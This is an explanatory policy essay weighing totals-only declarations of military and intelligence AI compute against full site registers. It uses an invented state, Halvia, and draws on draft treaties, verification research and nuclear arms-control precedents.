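# Declaring national-security AI compute as totals only, without sites or missions

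## What a totals-only declaration would contain

In a totals-only declaration, a state would report the total AI computing power that its armed forces and intelligence agencies hold, without listing sites or saying what the machines do. Computing power, or "compute", means the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. Arms controllers are interested in compute because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Unlike algorithms and data, which are easy to copy, chips are physical objects that sit in buildings and draw electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, makes this case at length. The idea of declaring totals borrows from nuclear treaties such as New START, which set aggregate limits on American and Russian weapons. Some authors instead want a register of every site, while others would have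 the military declare nothing.

For an invented state, Halvia, the whole document might look like this:

| Halvia: AI computing power of the armed forces and intelligence agencies | |
|---|---|
| Date of count | 1 January 2027 |
| Nvidia H100 | 20,000 chips |
| Domestic chip A (half the speed of an H100) | 24,000 chips |
| Imported chip B (twice the speed of an H100) | 4,000 chips |
| Total capacity | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
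| Peak electrical power, whole facilities | 40 megawatts |
| Northern region | 18,000 H100-equivalents |
| Central region | 15,000 H100-equivalents |
| Southern region | 7,000 H100-equivalents |

A foreign government reading this declaration learns roughly how large Halvia's holdings are and how they are divided among three parts of the country. The declaration doesn't reveal how many halls house the chips, or whether the chips are used to schedule supply convoys, sift intercepted messages or train new models.

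### The units

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. No bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability. Their definition covers graphics processors, Google's TPUs and even hardware that someone could repurpose for AI. They avoid the boundary problem by measuring capacity and ignoring labels. Halvia would need either the same approach or an agreed list of chip types.

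A chip count alone is a poor measure of computing power, because chips differ so much in speed. Of Halvia's 48,000 chips, 20,000 are as fast as an H100, 24,000 are half as fast, and 4,000 are twice as fast. Analysts therefore convert each type into H100-equivalents, a unit that Scher and colleagues define as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Halvia's total is 20,000 × 1 + 24,000 × 0.5 + 4,000 × 2 = 40,000 H100-equivalents.

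That conversion rests on rated speeds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's stock of AI chips, uses H100-equivalents in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) to add up products from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It cautions that Huawei's lead over Nvidia as a source of computing power in China is based on rated speed, which may not match real performance. Memory also matters, though Scher and colleagues judge it less important than raw speed. Two states with equal totals could therefore own chips that perform quite differently. That is tolerable for a declaration meant only to inform, but under a binding limit the parties would dispute every entry in the conversion table.

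A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The abbreviation causes a good deal of confusion because writers use it for two quantities. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures capacity, or how fast a machine can work, while FLOP on its own measures work done, for instance over a whole training run. Halvia's 40,000 H100-equivalents have a capacity of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and that figure would be the same if the machines had stood idle all year.

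Scher and colleagues give a worked example of how the total FLOP a cluster can perform depends on time as well as speed. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak rate on 8-bit numbers, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, the training-run size at which monitoring starts under their draft. The same chips need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the draft bans training runs. Given enough time, a small cluster can do the work of a large one, so any formula that converts a declared total into a statement about training runs must include time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of verification and enforcement measures in proposed AI agreements, note that an agreement can set its threshold in either FLOP per second or FLOP. A totals-only declaration always uses FLOP per second.

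The power figure also needs a label saying whether it covers the chips alone or whole facilities. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts, which allows for ordinary processors, networking, cooling and losses in the power supply. At that ratio, Halvia could truthfully report its holdings as 28 megawatts (chips alone) or 40 (whole facilities), and a reader who mistook the first figure for the second would understate the total by 30 percent. Power is also a poor proxy for chips, because data centres without AI chips use it too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, many of which could house AI clusters, and recommends tracking the chips themselves. The megawatts in Halvia's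 table are best used as a cross-check on the chip count.

### What goes into the sum

After settling the units, Halvia's officials would have to decide what to count. The obvious first rule is a minimum cluster size. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, and leave smaller clusters outside monitored facilities. That rule makes less sense for a national total than for a treaty about training runs, where a small isolated cluster poses little danger. It would omit a thousand military laboratories with 16 H100s each, which together would hold 16,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 40% of Halvia's declared total.

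Scher and colleagues count broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. A totals declaration would need a similar rule, or a state could lower its declared figure by moving chips into a warehouse.

Rented machines are a harder case, and the decision whether to count them may well change the total more than any other. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, but that figure excludes smuggled chips and the capacity they rent in data centres abroad. A military count limited to owned machines would also leave out rented capacity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points to partnerships in which defence contractors build military applications on the models of leading AI companies. If Halvia's army runs such a model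 in a commercial cloud, the computing power is included only if the declaration covers all the machines the army uses. The declaration would then need a rule for machines that serve the army and commercial customers at different times of day.

### The ladder of disclosure

Declaring only totals is one of several levels of disclosure. Here, a "mission-blind" declaration is one that leaves out what a cluster is for and which unit uses it. What the reader loses by that omission depends on the level of disclosure.

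| Rung | What Halvia would report | What "mission-blind" removes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No figure | Nothing is left to remove |
| National total | 40,000 H100-equivalents | The split between army, navy, air force and intelligence agencies |
| Regional totals | 18,000, 15,000 and 7,000 | The same split within each region |
| Site register | Location, chip types and quantities of every cluster | The unit at each address and the work it does there |
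| Use of each site | What each cluster runs, and for whom | The entire rung |

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, separate three questions that an export-control officer asks about a chip: where it is, who has it, and what they use it for. Each question requires its own methods. On-site inspectors, for example, can confirm a chip's location from serial numbers without learning what it is used for. Of these three facts, a mission-blind site register discloses only location. Halvia's totals give location only by region and identify the holder only as the national-security sector as a whole.

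On the two middle rungs, omitting missions denies readers a breakdown and keeps the secret fairly well. In a site register, the omission may protect very little, because an address often reveals the mission. Most analysts would quickly guess the purpose of a cluster inside a signals-intelligence base. Regional totals can reveal the same information if the regions are too small. If Halvia's south contains only one military data centre, the figure of 7,000 chips is the size of that data centre, and anyone with a map can identify the site. Halvia would do better to report a combined total for the south and the centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and warns that capacity figures, as well as locations, can reveal other strategic information. A total reveals less than a register, but it would still give Halvia's neighbours new information if they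 had supposed it to have 5,000 chips, or 200,000.

### Declaring, limiting and checking

Much writing on the subject runs together four things that a treaty could adopt separately.

Halvia makes a declaration when it states that it holds 40,000 H100-equivalents. It would accept a limit if it promised to hold no more than 50,000. Diplomats call a declaration without a limit a confidence-building measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes such measures as aiming to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation "rather than agreed limits and reductions". If Halvia declared 40,000 one year and 400,000 the next, it would break no promise, but its neighbours would learn of the increase.

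*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification of how large AI clusters are used into two tasks, checking that declared uses comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task includes making sure that nobody has hidden data centres. The same division applies to a stock of chips. If inspectors counted every chip that Halvia showed them and found 48,000, type by type as declared, they would confirm that the declared chips exist but would not know whether another 10,000 were running in a disused mine.

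Counting declared chips and searching for undeclared ones are both difficult. A physical count can go wrong, as in a case that Avellar and Grunewald describe. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Such fakes defeat the count of declared chips but don't affect the search for undeclared ones, which depends on sources such as satellites, sales records and informers.

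A bare total also makes the two parts hard to keep separate. Suppose a foreign satellite finds a cluster of 3,000 chips in a Halvian valley. If Halvia had filed a site register, foreign analysts could check it for the valley, and a missing entry would be evidence of a violation. With only the total, they cannot tell whether the 40,000 already includes the cluster.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace outside verification, and there is no reason to trust defence ministries more. But the Board lists the amount of computing power and its "coarse or fine" location among the properties that outsiders could verify now or soon. Halvia's table gives those quantities. However, the Board is considering developers who give some access, and verification would be harder with a military that declares totals precisely to avoid giving access.

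### Who receives the figure

A state can decide separately how much to disclose and to whom. Halvia, for example, could publish its national total and share its regional figures in confidence with only one rival.

Scher and colleagues vary the audience in this way in an appendix on how states might work up to their proposed treaty in stages. They present the stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China track AI hardware and make "limited declarations" of the data. In the second, the two exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering purpose, hardware, and the locations and capacities of data centres. Meanwhile, other countries begin voluntary disclosures with much less detail, giving the number of data centres and large models above agreed thresholds. The closest rivals thus see the most detail,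 while the wider group gets something like totals. Halvia might want the opposite, since it most wants to hide its sites from the neighbour it fears most.

A third possible reader is the state's own government. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for requiring domestic developers to report their hardware stockpiles to their own authorities. A foreign rival would learn nothing from these reports, but they could give a government some of the records it would need for an honest national figure, especially for rented capacity, which won't appear in any defence ministry's inventory.

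Epoch AI already publishes totals of this kind for the private sector, compiled from outside the companies. It estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and gives one combined figure for China. It doesn't list sites. The estimates are based on sales data, company accounts and analysts' reports, and the figure for Google's own chips has an uncertainty range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. A government's declaration would instead be signed by someone with access to the inventory.

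### The position in late 2026

No agreement in force requires a state to declare the computing power that its military or intelligence agencies use for AI, and no published draft appears to propose declaring only totals. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven of these include a registry of chip locations, and the comparison's list of policies has no entry for national totals. The "limited declarations" that Scher and colleagues propose come closest, but they are an early step towards a register of every cluster, which each party would have to update at least every 90 days.

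Recent diplomacy has focused on other measures. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel and the accompanying dialogue have no means of verification or enforcement and do not amount to arms control. In November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report on the agreement, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no declaration of computing power. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots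 agree to more talks* (2026) reported that United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended the same week with a plan for further talks but no firm commitment.

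## The case for declaring totals only

No published draft proposes declaring totals only, so the case for it has to be built from arguments made for other proposals. Some come from nuclear specialists who would put the exchange of information ahead of limits on weapons, and others from AI researchers who treat early declarations as a first step towards inspections. These arguments support the modest claim that a government unable to obtain a list of its rival's sites is better off with a single total than with no declaration, as long as the rival would face some consequence for lying.

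### What secret agencies might concede

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who count the transparency-security tradeoff among the important obstacles to arms control agreements. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and call this tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. Declaring only a total eases the tradeoff because a total gives no locations to target and so is of little use for an attack, though a rival would still learn something from it.

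National-security agencies disclose very little about AI. The US government's public inventory listed about 3,600 AI uses in 2025, but FedScoop notes that it leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) cites a statutory exemption while affirming the department's commitment to transparency. In February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit of 85 countries, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Governments that won't sign general principles are unlikely to declare every cluster. They may not declare a total either, since declaring a number would commit them to more than endorsing a principle would.

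The best evidence that secret agencies can tolerate a published total comes from their budgets. US law, as published by GovInfo, requires the president to disclose each year the total requested for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the country's intelligence agencies. The request for fiscal year 2021 was $61.9 billion, and *A/DNI Releases FY 2021 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), rules out disclosing "any and all subsidiary information" about particular agencies or programmes. For fiscal year 2026 the request was $81.9 billion, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025). A foreign reader can see that the request grew by almost a third in five years, but not which agencies or missions the money was for.

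The agencies did not volunteer their budget total, however. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Discloses National Intelligence Program Budget* recounts that the totals for 1997 and 1998 came out after the federation sued, and that officials then swore that any further disclosure would damage national security. The intelligence bureaucracy also strongly resisted disclosing the 2007 figure of $43.5 billion, which it released only because the law required it. So secret services can tolerate disclosing a total once somebody with authority over them demands it. No one has that authority over two rival states, so each government would have to overrule its own agencies.

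The 1963 nuclear test ban also supports settling for a narrower agreement. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that early that year Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection. A supporter of totals could argue that negotiators should likewise leave out sites and require only the total. The parallel is imperfect because the 1963 treaty covered only tests that outsiders could monitor without inspectors, and a national total of chips is much harder to check from outside.

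### How a rough figure narrows a worst-case guess

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on what nuclear experience can teach people working on AI verification, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that the graver a technology's consequences, the harder it is for governments to set aside worst cases. American planners never really stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In AI, one of the main fears is that an adversary will cross some key threshold first, and uncertainty about the adversary's capabilities encourages costly planning for the worst.

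Public information about AI chips is too incomplete to dispel such fears. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and identified the facilities that house 15% of the total. That leaves 4.5 million chips with no publicly known owner and about 17 million with no publicly known location. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than Epoch AI could learn from public sources, but a nervous planner could still suspect that a rival's army has many of the unaccounted-for chips.

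Suppose that Halvia's neighbour thinks there is a 70% chance that Halvia holds 40,000 H100-equivalents and a 30% chance that it holds 200,000. Halvia then declares 40,000. How far this should calm the neighbour depends on how likely a Halvia with 200,000 would be to declare 40,000 anyway. If we call that probability q, the remaining chance of the large holding is 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7):

| Chance that a large holder would declare 40,000 | Neighbour's remaining suspicion of 200,000 |
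|---|---|
| Certain | 30% |
| One in two | 18% |
| One in ten | 4% |

The declaration is worthless in the first row, because Halvia would have made it no matter what it held. It removes most of the worry in the last row, without a site visit. The numbers are invented, but in general an unverified figure carries information only to the extent that lying is risky or unattractive.

Some of that risk comes from the neighbour's own intelligence. Harack and colleagues think that satellite imagery and spying can reveal the broad shape of another state's investments in computing and power, though not what its computers are doing. If these sources make the neighbour confident that Halvia has no more than 100,000, a false declaration can't credibly exceed that number. The outside estimate therefore makes the declared figure more useful, and vice versa.

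Albertson (2026) makes a similar argument about information and limits in nuclear arms control. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t* proposes a successor to New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026. Albertson helped negotiate New START, yet thinks the successor's numerical limits are either "wholly unnecessary" or could safely be higher than the old ones. The new treaty's main purpose would be to avoid wasteful or costly misperceptions through notifications, inspections, regular meetings and exchanges of data on total nuclear arsenals.

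Daley makes the equivalent argument for AI. An agreement to warn each other is weaker than a cap on capability but still useful, because both sides can keep developing AI while reducing the harm from surprise. Such an agreement becomes plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last and when the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

None of these authors would stop at a bare total. Albertson wants inspectors at warhead stores to confirm the declared data, and proposes no special provisions for AI. Daley's test case is the declaration of large training runs, with monitoring, and Panda and McKeon argue for good verification. They support the claim that information has value without a limit, but supporters of totals have to defend for themselves the further claim that it has value without verification.

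### A statement that evidence can refute

A government that declares nothing can't be caught in a false declaration. Once Halvia has declared a national total of 40,000 H100-equivalents, its neighbour can show that the figure was false by finding more than 40,000. Regional totals are easier to disprove. If Halvia declared 7,000 in the south and foreign analysts found clusters there adding up to 9,000, they would disprove the southern figure even though the national total might still be true.

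A declared figure also gives the neighbour something definite to ask about. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a dispute procedure that would require a state receiving a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Under such a procedure, the neighbour could ask whether Halvia's total includes the valley cluster of 3,000 from the earlier example. If Halvia answered yes, it would confirm the site and leave only 37,000 to account for everything else. If it answered no, it would have to explain why the cluster falls outside the rules. Halvia might well refuse, but it would be refusing to answer a specific question about its own figure.

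A declared total also gives insiders a claim they can disprove. Without one, a Halvian officer who has seen the true inventory can leak a secret but can't show that the government has lied. Scher and colleagues would protect people who report falsified declarations and offer them asylum. They expect whistleblowers to help most where foreign intelligence struggles, such as with secret work inside military facilities.

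This argument applies only to totals that are too low, which evidence of extra chips can refute. A state might also inflate its total to frighten a neighbour. To refute an inflated total, the neighbour would have to prove that some of the declared chips do not exist, which is close to impossible without access.

### Definitions, offices and habits

Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". A first declaration would force officials to settle their counting rules. Two states that exchanged totals for a few years would discover where their definitions differ before any limit depended on them. Each state would also have to create an office to collect the figures from reluctant services, which would be useful under any stricter regime.

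Albertson values a new nuclear treaty partly because much of the practical knowledge of how to negotiate and run such agreements has vanished, and a modest treaty would let officials and Congress relearn it. The United States also has a small precedent in AI. *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), since superseded, told agencies to submit metrics on AI uses that they did not have to list individually.

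Limited declarations like these might be the first stage of a longer process, which Scher and colleagues sketch as a hypothetical. In that stage, American and Chinese leaders would also renounce the first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and researchers would start work on verification methods. In the second stage, the two states would add advance notice of major training runs to their confidential yearly reports. They would wait until the third stage to negotiate limits, including a ban on training above a set size, and to test ways of checking how chips are used. A formal agreement, with a register of sites, would follow.

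The order of the stages supports the totals-only position, because declarations come well before limits. But the second stage already goes beyond totals. States would disclose each system's location and purpose, with no separate provision for military clusters. Scher and colleagues even include sharing the locations of large data centres among the measures that states could begin today.

The American intelligence budget is mixed evidence on whether one disclosure leads to the next. In 2011 the government disclosed not only past budgets but also the coming year's request, $55 billion, though the president could have waived the requirement on security grounds. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Milestone in Intelligence Budget Disclosure* described this as a milestone in the "normalization" of intelligence budgeting. So a habit did form, but it produced a second total, and the 2020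 release still withheld every breakdown by agency. A state that wanted to avoid a site register could likewise publish a yearly total for computing power and cite it as proof that it had disclosed enough.

### False confidence

The main objection is that an unverified figure could leave its readers worse off than no figure at all. If Halvia declares 40,000 H100-equivalents but holds 200,000, a neighbour that believes the declaration may cut its own programme or move its analysts to other work. Without a declaration, the neighbour would have stayed on guard.

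Supporters can reply that no one has to believe a declaration. The neighbour keeps its satellites and informers, and should treat the figure as a claim by an interested party. Intelligence analysts probably will, but ministers looking for savings may be less careful, so a government that receives such a figure would be wise to publish it alongside its own estimate. The reply also relies on deterrence. Halvia will hesitate to lie if being caught would mean losing allies, trade or the benefits of the agreement.

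That second part of the reply holds only if Halvia does not expect to gain by lying. Let G be what Halvia gains from a false figure, L what it loses if others expose the lie, and p the probability that they do. Halvia expects to gain by lying whenever G is greater than p × L. If L is ten times G, this happens when the chance of exposure is below one in ten. If G is greater than L, Halvia gains even when exposure is certain.

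Under totals-only declarations, p is low because a discovered cluster rarely proves that the sum is false. Methods that record the hidden site data now in a form that can't be changed, so that inspectors can check it later, would raise p. Daley points out that a regime that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Similarly, evidence that Halvia's total was false will deter little if it arrives after Halvia has finished its work on the hidden chips.

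AI could also make G very large. Daley's bargain depends on neither side expecting a durable lead. If a state believes that a big enough lead in frontier AI would be lasting and decisive, it has little reason to give warning, and fear of damaging its reputation will not make it declare an honest total. The argument for totals is therefore strongest when both rivals expect to compete for many years and neither thinks it can win outright.

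## The case for a register of every site

A false total is hard to expose mainly because it comes without addresses. Halvia declares 48,000 chips but names no building where foreign inspectors could count them. If Halvia offered a tour, it would choose which rooms the inspectors saw, and they would have no record of what each room should contain. Supporters of a site register conclude that inspectors can't check a total on its own.

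Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a system of chip accounts modelled on the way inspectors track nuclear material. States would tell an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random, and the site's operator would have to produce those chips. Baker offers the scheme as evidence that reliable accounts are possible with methods that worked in nuclear arms control, not as a policy recommendation.

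Inspectors can detect missing chips with a small random sample. Suppose that Halvia lists all 48,000 chips but has secretly moved 2,400 of them (5%). Each random pick has a 95% chance of landing on a chip that is still there, so the chance that 60 picks all do so is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Inspectors who ask to see 60 chips therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% of the chips were missing, they would need about 300 picks for the same chance. This arithmetic assumes that Halvia can't fake serial numbers or claim that the requested chips have just been shipped out. Baker suggests countering the second trick by making each site hold its chips for a minimum period before shipping them on. If Halvia declared only a national total, inspectors would have no chip identifiers to sample from.

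### Article V of the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues require such a register in Article V of their draft treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. It would cover any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same jobs over a network. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would therefore have to be registered.

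Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find all such clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit the register to a new international technical body. It would then have to send that body updates every 90 days. Each entry would have to list the location, types and quantities of chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the interconnects (the hardware that links the chips).

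If the cluster in the Halvian valley held 3,000 H100s, its entry would contain an address, 3,000 serial numbers and a description of the network. Investigators could compare the serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster links than running a finished one, so the network description would help show what the site was for. A foreign analyst who read that the 3,000 chips had very fast links would know that the site was equipped to train models, even if the entry didn't mention which unit worked there.

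Several other rules would keep the register accurate between updates. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the move. It could not spread its chips across so many places that monitoring became infeasible. Inspectors would need physical access to every site, which might mean being able to reach each one within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

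The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the draft's own timetable. Under an appendix, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years to register the smallest. Even an honest state's first register would therefore have gaps. China would have a particular problem, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, whose owners may be reluctant to report them. A small cluster missing from an early register would be poor evidence of bad faith, but it would be much harder to excuse leaving out a hall of 10,000 chips, and most AI chips are in large facilities.

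### Separate buildings for AI chips

Under Article V, states should also avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers, because mixing them makes it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty, which forbade the parties to keep intercontinental missiles at space-launch facilities. They don't insist on the rule, since mixed data centres are common and separating the machines could be more trouble than monitoring them together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise favours gathering chips into fewer data centres. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

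The same reasoning could also support keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities. If Halvia's navy runs its chips inside a submarine base, an inspector who comes to count servers will also see the piers, so the navy has a good reason to refuse the visit. The inspector would see little besides the chips if the navy kept them in an ordinary building 50 kilometres away.

Such a rule would have its own drawbacks. Some military computers have to be on ships or at listening posts, where the data arrives. A separate hall would also need its own guards and secure cables, and an enemy could bomb it without hitting anything else.

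### Why voluntary or partial lists fall short

Scher and colleagues want every covered cluster on the list because their treaty is meant to ensure that no data centre capable of training a superintelligence escapes monitoring. For that purpose, the number of chips that inspectors miss matters more than the share they cover. By the draft's figures, 10,000 unmonitored H100s could reach the banned size of 10^24 FLOP in about 1.2 days, however many other chips were declared. Tracking only new production could therefore leave enough chips unmonitored for a banned training run, even if new chips soon far outnumbered the existing stock.

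Voluntary reporting would be easier to agree on, but Scher and colleagues think it would provide too little assurance. Some owners would refuse to take part, and those who took part still wouldn't trust each other, as China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

They are more open to collecting the list in waves, starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and adding those above 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors would have time to build up their capacity, but states would have more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres before their turn came.

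Technology might one day make the register unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that would exchange timed signals with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where each chip was. The system might reveal only a general location, which would suit a state willing to declare regional totals. In 2024 the report estimated that secure versions were at least two years away, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected chip security good enough for remote monitoring to take another two to five years. They argue that until then, inspectors can't check what chips are doing without first knowing where they are.

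These arguments are strongest for a treaty that bans something. If Halvia's neighbour only wants to know whether Halvia's programme is large or small, a few missing clusters of 20 chips make no difference. Making the register compulsory would not end the mutual suspicion either, because a state could still leave a site off, although the omission would then be a violation.

### What a total leaves unchecked

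The two tasks that Baker and colleagues set for verification, checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones, each have two parts. Declared work might not have happened as described, or it might have happened exactly as described and still break the rules. Undeclared work might run on clusters that inspectors know about, or on hidden ones. Applied to Halvia, this gives four checks:

| What inspectors would check | What they would need | What Halvia's total supplies |
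|---|---|---|
| Declared jobs ran as described | Records of the jobs and a way to test them | Nothing |
| Declared models, data and code follow the rules | Secure tests of the models, data and code | Nothing |
| Known clusters do no undeclared work | The capacity of each cluster and measurements from its machines | National capacity only |
| No hidden clusters exist | A list of declared sites to compare with any discovery | A sum that only a larger discovery can disprove |

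A register that lists every site but leaves out missions would not be enough to complete the first two checks either, because it contains no record of the work. But inspectors would at least know where to carry out those checks.

A total comes closest to being useful in the third check. Running all year, 40,000 H100-equivalents provide about 350 million chip-hours. If Halvia's declared jobs account for 300 million, it still has to explain 50 million. At half of peak speed, that is enough for a training run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, some 90 times the size that the draft treaty bans. Inspectors can calculate the 350 million from the total, but to confirm the 300 million they would have to attach power meters or other sensors to the machines, which requires knowing where the machines are.

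A gap in one check can make the others much less useful. Baker and colleagues point out that a government planning to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching forbidden work in a declared hall but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden one, Halvia would build a hidden hall, and the whole system would have only a roughly 10% chance of catching it.

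Site registers have this problem too, as the history of nuclear inspections shows. From the 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected nuclear facilities that governments had declared. The inspections made cheating at these facilities unattractive, and Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from one. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the inspectors missed. Part of Iraq's programme ran in buildings next to declared ones.

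Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites, up to 20 a year in each state, with access within 24 hours. But an executive council, whose founding members are the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, and these are the two states most capable of running a large secret programme.

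A useful register might also be much shorter than the one in Article V. Baker and colleagues deal only with activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they consider a registry of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. A register limited to sites with at least several thousand chips might list a handful of Halvian sites and leave out every small military laboratory.

### The concession to armed forces and intelligence agencies

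Under Article VII of the draft, states would accept continuous on-site checks of how they use the chips in every declared cluster. The methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared jobs. Paragraph 5 allows the technical body to vary these methods according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site would stay on the register, but it might get more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits.

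Scher and colleagues explain that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that some of their data centres may exceed the threshold without doing any AI work. They hope the paragraph will make the treaty more acceptable, but think someone would still have to verify that these sites were not doing dangerous AI work.

The concession may be worth less than it appears for the next few years, because it relies on automation and Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. Until better technology arrives, they expect that states would have to accept continuous on-site monitoring or switch the chips off. Paragraph 3 requires a shutdown wherever the technical body can't get enough assurance. A Halvian intelligence agency might therefore have to accept monitoring equipment in its own halls or go without AI.

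Scher and colleagues also worry that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if states see them as unfair. There is some reason to expect this, because the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, including those about which sites deserve gentler treatment, while Halvia could not. Every government would also have a motive to describe ordinary data centres as sensitive, and the technical body would have trouble disproving the claim without the access that the label restricts.

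### A list of targets

Supporters of totals can reply that a list of defence sites is also a list of targets. Under Article X of the draft treaty, the technical body would pass everything it receives, including registers, to the United States and China without filtering. Article XII permits military action to destroy AI hardware, normally as a last resort, against a state that is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of consolidating chips is that they become easier to watch and disable. Halvia's generals would be giving two great powers the addresses of data centres that could be attacked under the same treaty.

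Baker and colleagues acknowledge that declared sites could be targeted, but answer that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were, and that states can protect data centres through deterrence and physical shielding. The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. Baker notes that START I allowed either side to suspend nearly all of the treaty's verification in a crisis so that it could disperse its nuclear forces. A state can't move a hall with 10,000 chips away from its declared site the way it can move a missile on a truck.

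How much a register would help an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so listing those would give away little. Inspectors most need a list of the smaller sites, but listing those would also tell an attacker the most. Raising the size threshold for listing would reassure Halvia's generals, but inspectors could have found most of the remaining sites themselves.

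The register could also keep the most important states out of the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, among others, will join only if the treaty serves their security and economic interests, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. A register that omitted American or Chinese military clusters would leave out the sites that worry other states most. Supporters of totals would rather have a single total each from the United States and China than a complete list of sites from Halvia.

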